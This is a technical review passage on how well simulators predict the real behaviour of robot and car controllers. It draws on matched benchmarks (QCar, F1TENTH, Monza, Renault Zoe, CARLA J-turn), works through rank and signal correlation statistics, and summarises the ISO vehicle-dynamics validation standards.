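The simplest matched runs test a few basic movements. Pérez-Moro, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Educational robotics beyond ROS*, wrote a Python library that lets one program control both a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, and its model in the Webots simulator. They had the robot drive 25 cm using its wheel encoders, turn 90 degrees using its gyroscope, and approach an obstacle until its lidar gave a set reading. They then tuned a program in Webots that combined driving, turning and avoiding obstacles, and ran it successfully on the robot without changes.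 They describe the simulated and real runs as close and highly repeatable but give no error figures, since their aim was to prepare a university course.

A simulator does not need to be very accurate to test these movements. Each one ends when a sensor reaches a target value, so a sluggish motor mostly makes the robot take longer. Wheel slip would matter more, because an encoder counts wheel rotation and a robot with slipping wheels would stop short of 25 cm.

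Saeed and colleagues cite a review by Caleffi and colleagues of 38 studies of small self-driving cars, which found that researchers rarely examined differences between simulation and hardware in depth. Most reported successful transfer but gave no detailed quantitative analysis. Saeed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borse and colleagues in which a Robotino, a wheeled robot that can move in any direction, took about 1% longer to drive its routes than its Webots model did. Travel time alone doesn't show whether the robot weaved or cut corners.

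### Sixty runs with a QCar

Saeed and colleagues' matched benchmark is much more detailed. They built a hook-shaped corridor with cardboard walls and a median width of 67 cm, and recreated it in Gazebo. The route was about 10.6 m long, with a 200-degree bend and a final turn nearly as tight as the QCar can make.

They tested three steering controllers: Stanley; regulated pure pursuit, which steers toward a point 0.6 m ahead and slows down in bends; and vector pursuit, which adds a heading correction to pure pursuit's steering. Each controller followed paths from two planners. NavFn searches a grid without accounting for how tightly a car can turn, while Hybrid A* builds its path from arcs the car can drive. They ran each of the six combinations five times in each environment, and all 60 runs reached the goal.

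The simulated car averaged 0.16 to 0.22 m/s, less than half the real car's speed, so Saeed and colleagues compared the order of the six combinations rather than their absolute results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table also shows whether the three controllers ranked in the same order in both environments.

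| Measure | Rank correlation | Same controller order with Hybrid A*? | Same controller order with NavFn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (RMS) distance from the path | 0.886 | No | Yes |
| Largest distance from the path | 0.886 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in commanded speed | 0.943 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in commanded turning rate | 0.771 | Yes | Yes |
| Heading error | 0.371 | No | Yes |
| Time to reach the goal | 0.600 | No | No |
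| Average speed | 0.600 | No | No |
| Distance driven relative to the plan | −0.714 | No | No |
| Final distance from the goal | 0.029 | No | No |

The simulation ranked the controllers accurately on path-following and smoothness of commands, but poorly on measures that depend on how the car speeds up and slows down, such as the final distance from the goal. Both cars counted as having arrived once they were within 15 cm of the goal. The simulated car stopped almost at once, about 14 cm away, while the real car rolled on and finished 5 to 9 cm away on average.

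Some of the agreement between the simulation and the car was easy to achieve. Vector pursuit, as Saeed and colleagues implemented it, steers about 2.5 times as sharply as a steady bend requires, so the car moves inside the path until its corrections balance the extra steering. This flaw comes from the controller's formula, so a simulator can reproduce it without an accurate tyre or motor model. Vector pursuit's typical error was 12 to 18 cm in simulation and 9 to 14 cm on the car, while the other two controllers stayed below 7 cm in both. The simulation was less reliable for ranking controllers with similar errors. With Hybrid A*, regulated pure pursuit's error was 0.8 mm smaller than Stanley's in simulation but 11 mm larger on the car.

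Comparing simulation with hardware can also miss some software faults when both run identical code. Stanley's correction depends on the car's speed, but the program that ran it always supplied a speed of zero. The controller therefore used its minimum value of 0.1 m/s, and a sideways error of only 6.8 cm was enough to turn the wheels to their limit. The simulated and real cars both had this fault, so comparing them could not reveal it.

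The ranking also depended on tuning. When Saeed and colleagues lowered Stanley's gain in simulation, its commands stayed smoother than vector pursuit's on Hybrid A* paths. On NavFn paths, Stanley's commands became at least as rough as vector pursuit's at two of the four lower settings.

### What six points can establish

Spearman's formula, as *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, gives it, is

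ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's ranks in simulation and on hardware. With six items, N(N² − 1) is 210, so ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. For changes in commanded speed, the only disagreement was that the two smoothest combinations swapped places. Each moved by one rank, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 2/35 = 0.943. Two swaps of neighbours give the 0.886 for distance from the path. For changes in turning rate, Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.771.

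Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, and 12 of those orders give a correlation of 0.886 or more with any given order. If the simulated order were unrelated to the real one, the probability of a correlation that high would be 1.7%, or 3.3% counting equally strong negative correlations. The University of Washington's table of critical values lists 0.886 as the two-sided 5% threshold for six items. The correlations for both path-following measures equal this threshold, and the one for changes in commanded speed exceeds it. The correlation for turning rate, 0.771, is below both this threshold and the more lenient one-sided threshold of 0.829 in the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

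Even these thresholds are too lenient, because the six combinations are not independent. They consist of three controllers, each tested with two planners, and a random guess puts three controllers in the right order one time in six. The correlation can also be high when the simulator picks the wrong planner every time. Suppose one controller takes the top two places, another the next two and the third the last two. If the simulator ranks the controllers correctly but reverses the planners for each one, three pairs of neighbours swap places, so Σd² is 6 and the correlation is still 0.829.

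Spearman's formula also ignores the size of the difference between items ranked in the wrong order. In the comparison of typical distance from the path, one swapped pair of combinations differed by 11 mm on the car and the other by 50 mm, but both swaps lowered the correlation equally. Some researchers therefore report the mean maximum rank violation, which penalises each wrong order by the size of the difference on the real hardware (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, 2026). It takes the largest such difference for each item and averages them. For the QCar, that gives (11 + 11 + 50 + 50 + 0 + 0)/6, or about 20 mm.

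### The effect that the simulation missed

The choice of planner affected steering smoothness much more on the QCar than in Gazebo, so an engineer relying on the Gazebo results would have underestimated its effect. In Gazebo, switching from NavFn to Hybrid A* changed the RMS angular acceleration, which measures how abruptly the commanded turning rate varies, by at most 0.030 rad/s². On the QCar, the same switch raised it by 0.141 to 0.843 rad/s², or about 60%.

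| Controller | Effect of Hybrid A* in simulation (rad/s²) | Effect on the QCar (rad/s²) | QCar's speed, Hybrid A* ÷ NavFn | QCar's angular acceleration, Hybrid A* ÷ NavFn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated pure pursuit | −0.016 | +0.141 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| Stanley | −0.023 | +0.524 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| Vector pursuit | +0.030 | +0.843 | 1.28 | 1.65 |

Saeed and colleagues connect the difference to speed. The commanded speed was the same for both planners, but the real car, which had an open-loop throttle, drove 0.05 to 0.17 m/s faster on Hybrid A* paths than on the other planner's. In Gazebo, where the car held its commanded speed perfectly, the planners' average speeds differed by less than 0.03 m/s.

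A car that follows a path of curvature κ at speed v turns at a rate ω = vκ. If it drives the same path faster, it turns faster at every point and also reaches the next change of curvature sooner. At constant speed,

dω/dt = v²·dκ/ds,

where s is distance along the path, so angular acceleration grows with the square of speed. Squaring the speed ratios in the table gives predicted increases of 75% for regulated pure pursuit, 25% for Stanley and 64% for vector pursuit. The measured increases were 60%, 60% and 65%, which fits vector pursuit very well and Stanley badly.

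However, the square law probably overstates the effect of speed. Saeed and colleagues measured commanded turning rates, which are the commanded speed multiplied by the curvature. The real car's extra speed made the curvature change sooner but did not affect the commanded speed, so the increase should be proportional to speed rather than to its square. This gives increases of 32%, 12% and 28%, or about half of the measured effect at most.

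The paths may account for some of the remaining difference. Hybrid A* ran the same code in simulation and on the real car, but the two versions of NavFn came from different releases of ROS 2. NavFn's simulated path was 40 cm longer than its path on the real track, while the two Hybrid A* paths differed by only 11 cm. The idealised speed response is still the most likely single cause, because it removed a speed difference that was clear on the real car. Repeating the simulation with the QCar's measured throttle response and the same stored paths would show how much the idealised response explains.

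The planner's effect on tracking accuracy was too uncertain on the car to compare with the effect in simulation. With vector pursuit, Hybrid A* increased the typical error by 60 mm in simulation and reduced it by 50 mm on the car. However, the 95% confidence interval for the real effect ran from a reduction of 107 mm to an increase of 3 mm. Five runs are enough to detect a large change in smoothness, but not a change in tracking error when the error varies this much between runs.

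### When the best simulated controller loses on the car

Computing time hardly mattered for the QCar's three controllers. *A critical evaluation of Pure Pursuit, MPC and MPCC* (Kong, Fisher and Evans, 2024) compared controllers with very different computing needs on an F1TENTH, the 1:10-scale racing car now called RoboRacer. Pure pursuit and MPC followed a racing line computed in advance. Model predictive contouring control (MPCC) chose its own line and speed while driving, balancing progress against distance from the centre of the track.

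In simulation on three Grand Prix circuits, MPCC was on average about 3 seconds a lap faster than the other controllers. Kong and colleagues then added noise and delays to the car's position and commands, and judged MPC the best controller overall because it handled these disturbances best. On the real car, pure pursuit came first, MPCC second and MPC last.

On the car, pure pursuit issued 8.77 commands a second, MPC 5 and MPCC 3.07, or one command every 114, 200 and 326 ms respectively. Kong and colleagues had tested delays in simulation only up to 100 ms, which is shorter than any of these intervals. They attribute the results on the car to computing delay. That explains why pure pursuit performed best but not the rest of the order, since MPCC had the lowest command rate and still did better than MPC. The evidence from the car is also weak, because it consists of a plot of the three paths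 without tracking errors or lap counts.

Kellerman (2026), in *From Simulation to Reality*, an article on Stellenbosch University's website, describes research by the same Kong. The article links to a separate item in the university's repository and gives different figures, so it appears to describe another, fuller study rather than the 2024 paper that Saeed and colleagues cite. It reports that MPC and MPCC at first could not complete a lap at their target speeds, mainly because of localisation problems. The car estimated its position by matching lidar scans to a map, which works poorly in a long, smooth corridor. The estimate was also 226 ms old on average, a delay that adds 65 degrees of phase lag if the car weaves at 5 rad/s. At 2 m/s, the car would be 45 cm ahead of its estimated position.

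Kong smoothed the position estimates, used them to predict the car's current position, and penalised rapid steering on straights. MPC then drove smoothly at up to 2 m/s. This improvement is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of command rates, although it doesn't show which of the three changes mattered most. MPCC still failed. The onboard computer could update its commands only 3 times a second, compared with 19 for the other controllers, so at 1 m/s the car travelled 33 cm between updates instead of about 5 cm.

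*MPCC-Based Real-Time Autonomous Racing on the F1TENTH Car*, a student project at the Indian Institute of Science, moved MPCC to ACADOS, a faster optimisation package, and ran it in real time on the physical car. Kong's result is therefore specific to one implementation on one computer. Still, *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) reports that the best-performing methods on real F1TENTH cars were closer to classical techniques than to MPC. The one tested at the highest speed, 11 m/s, was a version of pure pursuit with a Pacejka tyre model added.

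Engineers can detect much of this problem before they drive the car. They can time each controller on the vehicle's computer to find how much delay to add to the simulation, and use a recorded drive to measure how late and noisy the position estimates are. A simulator with exact positions and no computing delay favours the most complex controller.

### Tuning a simulator to predict rankings

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced a widely used way to measure how well simulated scores predict real ones. Their nine navigation programs drove a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, around a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory. Three room layouts, five routes and three repeats gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and Kadian and colleagues matched each one with a run in the scanned replica. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the programs'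 simulated and real scores:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)/√(Σ(x − x̄)²·Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x and y are a program's simulated and real scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Unlike Spearman's measure, it uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was initially as low as 0.18 because all but one of the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. One reason for the mismatch was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped on contact. Some programs had learned during training to use this sliding as a shortcut.

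Kadian and colleagues tried 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, which produced the correlation of 0.844, had no sliding and no movement error. It still ranked five of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order on a score that combines success with path length. They used the same real runs to choose the setting and to score it, so 0.844 probably overstates how well the tuned simulator would predict results for new programs. The simulator did best without movement error even though real robots do not move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of this error was wrong. Removing a bad model of a real effect can therefore improve correlation, even though the simulator then leaves out the effect.

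Later studies found that the correlation depends heavily on how closely the simulated task matches the real one. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, tested five image-processing networks on robot arms and a robot hand. Scores from a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, while scores from simulations of the same tasks, with the same number of training examples, had a correlation of 0.895. In those comparisons, they trained the real robots on real examples. When they moved policies trained in simulation directly to hardware, only a navigation task transferred well. In a simple reaching task, success fell from 80–97% to zero.

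More recent work on robot arms reports very high agreement between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its simulated picking tests and 752 real ones. *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, even though simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. However, a random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six on each task. Slow picking tasks are also weak evidence for how well simulation predicts the behavior of a car near its limit of grip.

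### What a 1:10-scale car cannot show

When a small car drives a one-tenth-scale track using the same share of its grip as a full-size car, everything happens about 3.2 times as fast. Cornering at speed v around a bend of radius R takes a lateral acceleration of v²/R, so for the same acceleration, a radius 10 times smaller lowers the speed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The small car therefore covers a tenth of the distance at about a third of the speed.

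| On a 1:10-scale car | Full-size equivalent |
|---|---|
| QCar's highest average speed, 0.67 m/s | 2.1 m/s (8 km/h) |
| F1TENTH at 6 m/s | 19 m/s (68 km/h) |
| F1TENTH at 11 m/s | 35 m/s (125 km/h) |
| QCar's steering lag, 0.16 s | 0.5 s |
| One MPCC decision at 3 per second, 0.33 s | 1.05 s |

The QCar benchmark was therefore equivalent to driving at little more than walking pace, so it cannot show whether the ranking would hold on a main road. Small-scale tests can miss problems with tyres, but they can also exaggerate problems with computing delay. A controller that fails on a small racing car because it takes 0.33 seconds to decide might manage on a full-size car, which leaves it more time and has room for a faster computer.

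F1TENTH cars can reach the speeds at which tyre slip matters, but hardware tests often stay below them. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026), the real car reached 6 m/s, and the most aggressive driving was done only in simulation. Slip and other unmodelled effects would have been more prominent at higher speeds, so the tests did not show how well the simulator matches the car where a mismatch is most likely.

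Even at equivalent speeds, a small car's tyres may respond differently from a full-size car's. The two cars drift off line in the same proportion only if their tyres have the same cornering stiffness relative to the car's weight. A 1,600 kg car with 120,000 N/rad at each axle has a total stiffness of about 15 times its weight per radian. A 3 kg model would need about 450 N/rad in total to match, but small rubber tyres aren't designed to meet that figure. Body roll and the shift of weight between wheels also depend on the centre of gravity's height relative to the car's width.

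A QCar lacks much of a full-size car's hardware, including hydraulic brakes, an anti-lock system and a gearbox, and a small servo turns its wheels. In *Design and Implementation of Path Trackers for Ackermann Drive based Vehicles* (2020), Patnaik and colleagues ran the same pure pursuit and PID code in Gazebo and on a passenger car, and pure pursuit was as easy to tune on the car as in simulation. The car still differed from the simulation in its late and imprecise steering, which engineers can measure only on the full-size system.

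## Full-size vehicles: replayed commands and matched manoeuvres

Steering lag, brake response and tyre behaviour vary between cars, so engineers have to measure them on the car they want to simulate. They can then replay recorded commands through the simulated car to test the vehicle model, or run the same controller on the real and simulated cars and compare the results. Full-size tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and most published ones involve one car and only a few runs.

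### Replaying a recorded drive

For a replay test, the real car logs its commands and motion against the same clock. An engineer then starts the simulated car at the recorded position, heading and speed, sends it the same commands at the same times, and compares its path, speed and yaw rate with the recording.

The choice of recorded signal determines which parts of the model the test covers. Replaying the steering angle that the controller requested tests the steering and tyre models together, while replaying the angle measured at the wheels leaves out the steering model. If the simulated car matches the real one with measured angles but not with requested ones, the error is in the steering model.

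Speed and yaw rate are usually more informative than the path, because path errors grow with time even when the model's error is constant. If the simulated car's yaw rate is wrong by Δr at speed v, then after t seconds

sideways error ≈ ½·v·Δr·t².

With a yaw-rate error of 0.5 degrees per second at 15 m/s, the simulated car is 26 cm off after 2 seconds and 6.5 m off after 10 seconds. A path error is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the replay. Engineers can limit the accumulated error by restarting the simulated car from the recorded state every few seconds.

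A good replay does not guarantee that a controller will behave the same way in simulation and on the road. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, say that open-loop tests cannot establish closed-loop behaviour. A simulated car that turns 5% too little in a 90-degree bend leaves it 4.5 degrees off course and is about 8 m off line after another 100 m, but a controller would easily correct this error. If the model instead omits a 0.1-second steering delay, the replayed path at 15 m/s shifts by only 1.5 m and the final heading is correct. On the real car, however, that delay reduces the phase margin of a controller with a crossover frequency of 5 rad/s by 29 degrees, which may be enough to make the car weave.

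### Fitting a model to a vehicle

System identification means fitting a model's parameters to measurements of the real vehicle. Engineers begin with what they can measure directly, such as the wheelbase, the mass and the load on each axle. They then drive manoeuvres that each depend on only a few unknowns. A sudden steering command reveals the steering lag, hard braking reveals the brake response, and driving in steady circles reveals the balance between front and rear tyres. An optimiser adjusts the remaining parameters to minimise a total error such as

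J = Σ[(r_sim − r_real)²/σ_r² + (v_sim − v_real)²/σ_v²],

where r is yaw rate, v is speed, and each σ is the typical measurement noise, which puts the two signals on a common scale.

The steady circle shows how one of these fits works. The earlier formula for a steady turn, r = vδ/(L + Kv²), rearranges to

K = (vδ/r − L)/v².

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m drives at 15 m/s with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees. The kinematic model predicts a yaw rate of 11.1 degrees per second. If the gyroscope measures 9.9, K is about 0.0015 s²/m.

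This measurement cannot determine the stiffness of each axle's tyres, because many combinations give the same K. The 1,600 kg car in the earlier example has a stiffness of 120,000 N/rad at each axle. With 80,000 N/rad at the front and about 73,800 at the rear, it would follow the same circles, but its rear tyres would slip by 1.4 degrees instead of 0.9 and it would respond differently to a swerve. To tell the two cars apart, an engineer has to measure sideslip or steer quickly.

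The last step is to check the fitted model against data not used to fit it. An optimiser can offset one error with another, such as too much tyre grip with too little steering, and the combination may fail in the next manoeuvre. Another stretch of the same drive is a weak check because the tyres, load and road surface are the same, so a different manoeuvre on another day is better. In their mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore separate real data used to build a simulation from real data used to evaluate it. Only 61 of the studies report more than one of these types of measure: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

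In *Simulation-Driven Optimization of Stanley Controller Gains for Enhanced Tracking*, Pérez-Villeda, Mühlbacher and Mautner-Lassnig recorded CHASI, an 80 cm long robot that steers like a car, following a path with two sharp curves. It ran noticeably wide in the curves. In the Stage simulator with default settings, the robot followed the same path much more closely, so tuning the controller there would have had little to correct. The researchers then used an optimiser to adjust five simulator parameters until the simulated path resembled the real one. The delays in speed and steering changed most, from almost zero to about 0.68 and 0.15 (presumably seconds).

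With these settings fixed, they tuned the gain of a Stanley controller for three speed ranges, changing it from 0.5 in all three to 0.17, 0.60 and 0.61. The real robot's tracking error fell by 51%, but they tuned and tested on the same path, so the new gains may suit that path better than others. The fitted speed delay is also doubtful. Their error measure, dynamic time warping, stretches the two recordings in time to align them before comparing them, which removes much of the evidence about when the robot sped up or slowed down.

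In *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, Krecht (2026) recreated a racing circuit and a car for the Shell Eco-marathon, an energy-efficiency competition, and validated the model with data from tests of the real car. Because the contest rewards efficiency, such a model can be useful even if it is inaccurate when the tyres are close to losing grip.

### What the ISO standards require

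The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standards for validating simulated passenger cars, each limited to one type of manoeuvre. ISO 19364, *Passenger cars* (2016), covers steady circular driving and requires at least three physical tests of an existing car. The driver can follow a circle, normally of 100 m radius, at several speeds, or hold a constant speed and vary the steering. Alternatively, a robot can turn the steering wheel slowly, at no more than 13.5 degrees per second, until the car reaches its limit.

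Engineers compare lateral acceleration, steering-wheel angle, sideslip and roll. They plot the simulated results against lateral acceleration, draw tolerance boundaries around them, and check whether the measurements fall inside. Comparing sideslip can expose the wrong pair of tyre stiffnesses in the example above. Engineers may adapt the model to test conditions, such as road friction, but the standard forbids manipulating the model's input data to get a better match.

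ISO 19365, the *Passenger cars* (2016) standard for stability-control tests, covers a violent swerve called sine with dwell. The car coasts from 80 km/h in its highest gear while a robot turns the steering wheel one way and then the other at 0.7 cycles per second, holding the second peak for half a second. The robot steers further with each run. Engineers compare steering-wheel angle, yaw rate and lateral acceleration at specified moments.

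The model needs much more detail for the swerve than for the steady circle. Shock absorbers and moments of inertia have little effect in a steady turn but matter in a swerve. The model must also reproduce the loss of sideways tyre force at large slip angles and the behaviour of the stability-control system, including its delays and the order in which it applies the brakes. A tool should pass the steady-turn test first, and the standard advises against using one that cannot. A related standard, ISO's *Passenger cars validation of vehicle dynamics simulation* (ISO 22140), covers the response to sudden steering.

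Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a simulation will be accurate in other manoeuvres. Both 2016 standards state that the validation is significant only for the small part of a car's handling that the test covers. They apply to the tested car and its variants, and neither evaluates the software that drives an autonomous car.

### One lap of Monza with eight vehicle models

Sagmeister and colleagues measured how the choice of vehicle model affects the apparent performance of a controller. Their reference was a lap that the Technical University of Munich's autonomous race car drove at Monza in June 2023, reaching speeds of up to 267 km/h and lateral accelerations of up to 15 m/s². They gave the team's MPC controller the target trajectory from the real lap and had it drive a simulated car.

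Their most detailed model includes individual wheels, suspension, aerodynamic forces, Pacejka's tyre formula and actuator delays. They had no data for the race tyres or the exact suspension geometry, so they started from a road tyre and adjusted the parameters until the simulated car and controller together matched the recording. They then made seven altered versions and ran each model 30 times, because small differences in timing and in the controller's optimiser changed the result between runs.

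One of their measures was the largest distance from the intended path. The other, which they call disparity, compares the whole lap:

D = (1/S)∫(d_sim − d_real)²·|d_real| ds,

where d is the distance from the path, s the position along the track and S the length of the lap. The factor |d_real| gives more weight to places where the real car was far off its path.

| Vehicle model | Average gap to the real car's largest path error | Disparity compared with the detailed model |
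|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | About 0.1 m | – |
| 10% less downforce | About 0.1 m | Within 1% |
| No actuator delay | About 0.1 m | Higher |
| No shift of weight between wheels | About 0.2 m | About 9% lower |
| 10% less tyre grip | 0.3–0.4 m | Within 11% |
| Simplified Magic Formula | 0.3–0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Single-track model | 0.3–0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Linear tyres | 0.3–0.4 m | About three times as high |

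All the models except the one with less grip tended to make the controller look better than it was on the track. The single-track model, which Sagmeister and colleagues describe as the usual choice for evaluating such controllers, underestimated the largest path error by over 40%. A team using it could approve a controller that leaves too little room at the edge of the track.

They also repeated the lap in simulation at other speeds, using the detailed model as the reference because they had no real laps to compare. Most simplifications mattered more as the car approached its limit. Near the limit, a 10% reduction in grip had over 18 times the effect of any simplification, but at low acceleration the model with reduced grip was the closest to the reference. Ignoring actuator delay mattered at every speed. Engineers with limited time should therefore measure tyre grip and actuator delay before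 modelling the suspension in detail. Sagmeister and colleagues give similar advice and recommend against linear tyres and single-track models.

The agreement with the real car is less certain than the ranking of the simplifications. It is based on one real lap, and Sagmeister and colleagues describe no separate lap for checking the fitted model. They also fitted the parameters with this controller in the loop, so another controller might reveal further model errors. Their controller is designed to be unusually tolerant of such errors, and they expect simpler controllers to show larger differences between models.

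### Four steering controllers on a Renault Zoe

Tests of ordinary cars provide evidence at lower speeds. In 2016, Dominguez, Ali and colleagues used an automated Renault Zoe and their own simulator for *Comparison of lateral controllers for autonomous vehicle*, going somewhat faster than the 10 km/h of Patnaik and colleagues' passenger-car test.

Dominguez and colleagues ran the same driving software in simulation and on a real car, using simulated actuators fitted to the real ones. On a 1 km campus route with a 30 km/h speed limit, they compared pure pursuit, Stanley and two controllers based on the kinematic model. One of these used sliding-mode control, and the other controlled how fast the car moved sideways towards its path. The four controllers ranked in the same order in simulation and on the car, although the simulated errors were smaller. The team attributes this difference to uneven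 ground and imprecise modelling.

They then simulated a 5 km route at speeds of up to 90 km/h because they did not yet have permission to drive autonomously on public roads.

| Controller | Real car, up to 30 km/h: 75% of errors below | Real car: largest error | Simulation, up to 90 km/h: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 11 cm | 36 cm | 32 cm |
| Stanley | 9 cm | 40 cm | 33 cm |
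| Sliding mode | 7 cm | 40 cm | Under 10 cm |
| Lateral speed | 6.5 cm | 30 cm | Under 10 cm |

Stanley became unstable above 25 km/h on this simulated route when it used its low-speed settings, as mentioned earlier. Even with a second set of parameters for higher speeds, it was less accurate than pure pursuit, with 75% of its errors below 11 cm compared with 5 cm for pure pursuit. Stanley had been the more accurate of the two on the real car at low speed.

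The simulated car's instability is an untested prediction, because the real car drove at no more than 30 km/h and its runs barely overlap with the speeds at which the simulation became unstable. The summary by Saeed and colleagues can make the instability look like a false alarm, but the real runs don't show that it was one.

The prediction is plausible, because Stanley turns the wheels by the full heading error at any speed, and the same wheel angle changes a faster car's heading more quickly. For the heading correction alone, the crossover frequency is about v/L, the speed divided by the wheelbase. With a wheelbase of 2.6 m, that is 2.7 rad/s at 25 km/h and 9.6 rad/s at 90 km/h. A steering delay of 0.2 seconds would reduce the phase margin by 31 degrees at the lower speed and 110 degrees at the higher one. Stanley's correction for sideways distance reduces the margin further.

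### Correlated signals in real traffic

*Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control* (García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023) compared an MPC steering controller in CARLA and in real traffic. The route was about 3 km long, with tight curves and three roundabouts, and traffic moved at 20 to 40 km/h. The real car was a Citroën C4. CARLA had no model of it, so the simulation used a Toyota Prius.

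The controller predicts the car's position at four points over the next 25 m. García Daza and colleagues tried spacing the points evenly and placing more of them close to the car. The closer spacing reduced the error on all six curves and roundabouts they analysed, both in simulation and on the road. On the tightest curve, the car's typical distance from the path fell from 42 to 14 cm on the road and from 32 to 9 cm in CARLA. The better design could therefore be chosen in simulation, although the simulator underestimated the remaining error.

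García Daza and colleagues used two measures of similarity between signals. The first, the Pearson correlation, was used in the previous section to compare scores, but here it compares two signals moment by moment. The second, the maximum normalised cross-correlation (MNCC), is calculated by sliding one signal along the other to find the best alignment, multiplying the two together, and dividing by the energy of the stronger signal. If one signal is exactly twice the other, the Pearson correlation is 1 and the MNCC is 0.5.

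| Signal | Pearson, even spacing | Pearson, closer points | MNCC, even spacing | MNCC, closer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the path | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Angle of the front tyres | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lateral jerk | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

These are averages over the six curves and roundabouts. The correlation for tyre angle is high largely because any two cars that stay in the lane have to steer left and right in the same places. Distance from the path is more informative because it measures the error the controller failed to correct. The correlation for distance fell with the better design, probably because the remaining errors were small and depended more on disturbances that differed between the road and the simulator.

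A high correlation can also hide a constant offset. The Pearson correlation subtracts each signal's average and divides by its spread, so adding 20 cm to every simulated position error leaves it unchanged. The average squared difference between a simulated signal x and a real signal y shows what it misses:

average (x − y)² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (σ_x − σ_y)² + 2σ_xσ_y(1 − r),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, σ_x and σ_y the spreads, and r the correlation. The three terms represent the offset, the difference in size and the difference in shape. A perfect correlation removes only the last term.

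In García Daza and colleagues' results, correlation was sometimes high even when the simulated and real values differed in size. On the tightest curve, with the closer prediction points, they report a tyre angle of 3.51 degrees on the road and 6.4 degrees in CARLA, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and an MNCC of 0.86. If the simulated angle had been 1.8 times the real one throughout the curve, the MNCC would have been 0.55, so the ratio between the two was not constant. In one roundabout, with even spacing, the correlation for jerk was 0.86 but the MNCC was only 0.29, which they attribute to a difference in amplitude.

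Neither measure is good at detecting delay. The MNCC removes delay when it aligns the signals, and delay hardly changes the Pearson correlation when the signals vary slowly. For a steady oscillation of ω radians per second, a delay of T seconds lowers the Pearson correlation to cos(ωT). With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the correlation is 0.995 for steering at 0.5 rad/s but 0.54 at 5 rad/s. A simulator can therefore score almost perfectly on a recording of smooth driving even if it omits a delay large enough to destabilise the controller in a swerve. Testers need to report the offset, the typical difference and the delay in physical units alongside any correlation.

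### A J-turn in CARLA and on a Mini Cooper

The J-turn study by Chandra Shekar and colleagues shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of tests. Their controller, G-Maneuver, follows a schedule of five phases: reversing, steering, counter-steering, accelerating and braking. It switches phase at set thresholds, chiefly the reverse speed at which it starts to steer and the change of heading at which it counter-steers. In earlier work, language-model agents revised the schedule after each simulated trial, always on dry asphalt and from the same starting state. The reported success rate under those conditions was 90.11%.

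Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, one for every combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the start, four speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, and be settled for the last half-second of the manoeuvre, with a yaw rate of at most 20 degrees per second and a sideslip of at most 15 degrees. Only 215 trials (18.7%) completed the turn, and 195 (16.9%) met both requirements.

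| Condition in CARLA | Trials accepted |
|---|---|
| Speed threshold of 10 m/s | 37.5–56.2%, depending on the heading threshold |
| Speed threshold of 14 or 18 m/s | 0–12.5%, depending on the heading threshold |
| Start 0.5 s after placing the car | 0% |
| Start 2.5 to 6.5 s after placing the car | 17.0–27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy (friction 0.9) | 20.1% |
| Rain (friction 0.6) | 22.6% |
| Fog (friction 0.85) | 4.9% |

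Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11% to conditions that were absent from the controller's training. That overstates the effect of the road and weather, because the average also depends on the speed and heading thresholds, which are settings of the controller. Six of the 12 threshold combinations never succeeded, and including them lowers the average regardless of the conditions.

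Some of the failures may also have come from the simulator. All trials with a 0.5-second wait before the start failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension after CARLA placed it in the scene. The best pair of thresholds succeeded in 54 of 96 trials (56.2%), but its success rate was 75% among trials with a longer wait. In the fog trials, the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so their low success rate cannot be attributed to fog. The 16.9% is evidence that the controller is fragile, but it is not an estimate of how often the trained controller would fail on real roads.

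The scoring rule also changed the conclusion. The test software's built-in score counted any rotation after the controller had finished and accepted errors of up to 25 degrees. The best combination under that score was a speed threshold of 18 m/s and a heading threshold of 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. None of those trials passed the stricter test, because the car had turned only about 158 degrees when the controller finished and coasted through the rest of the rotation.

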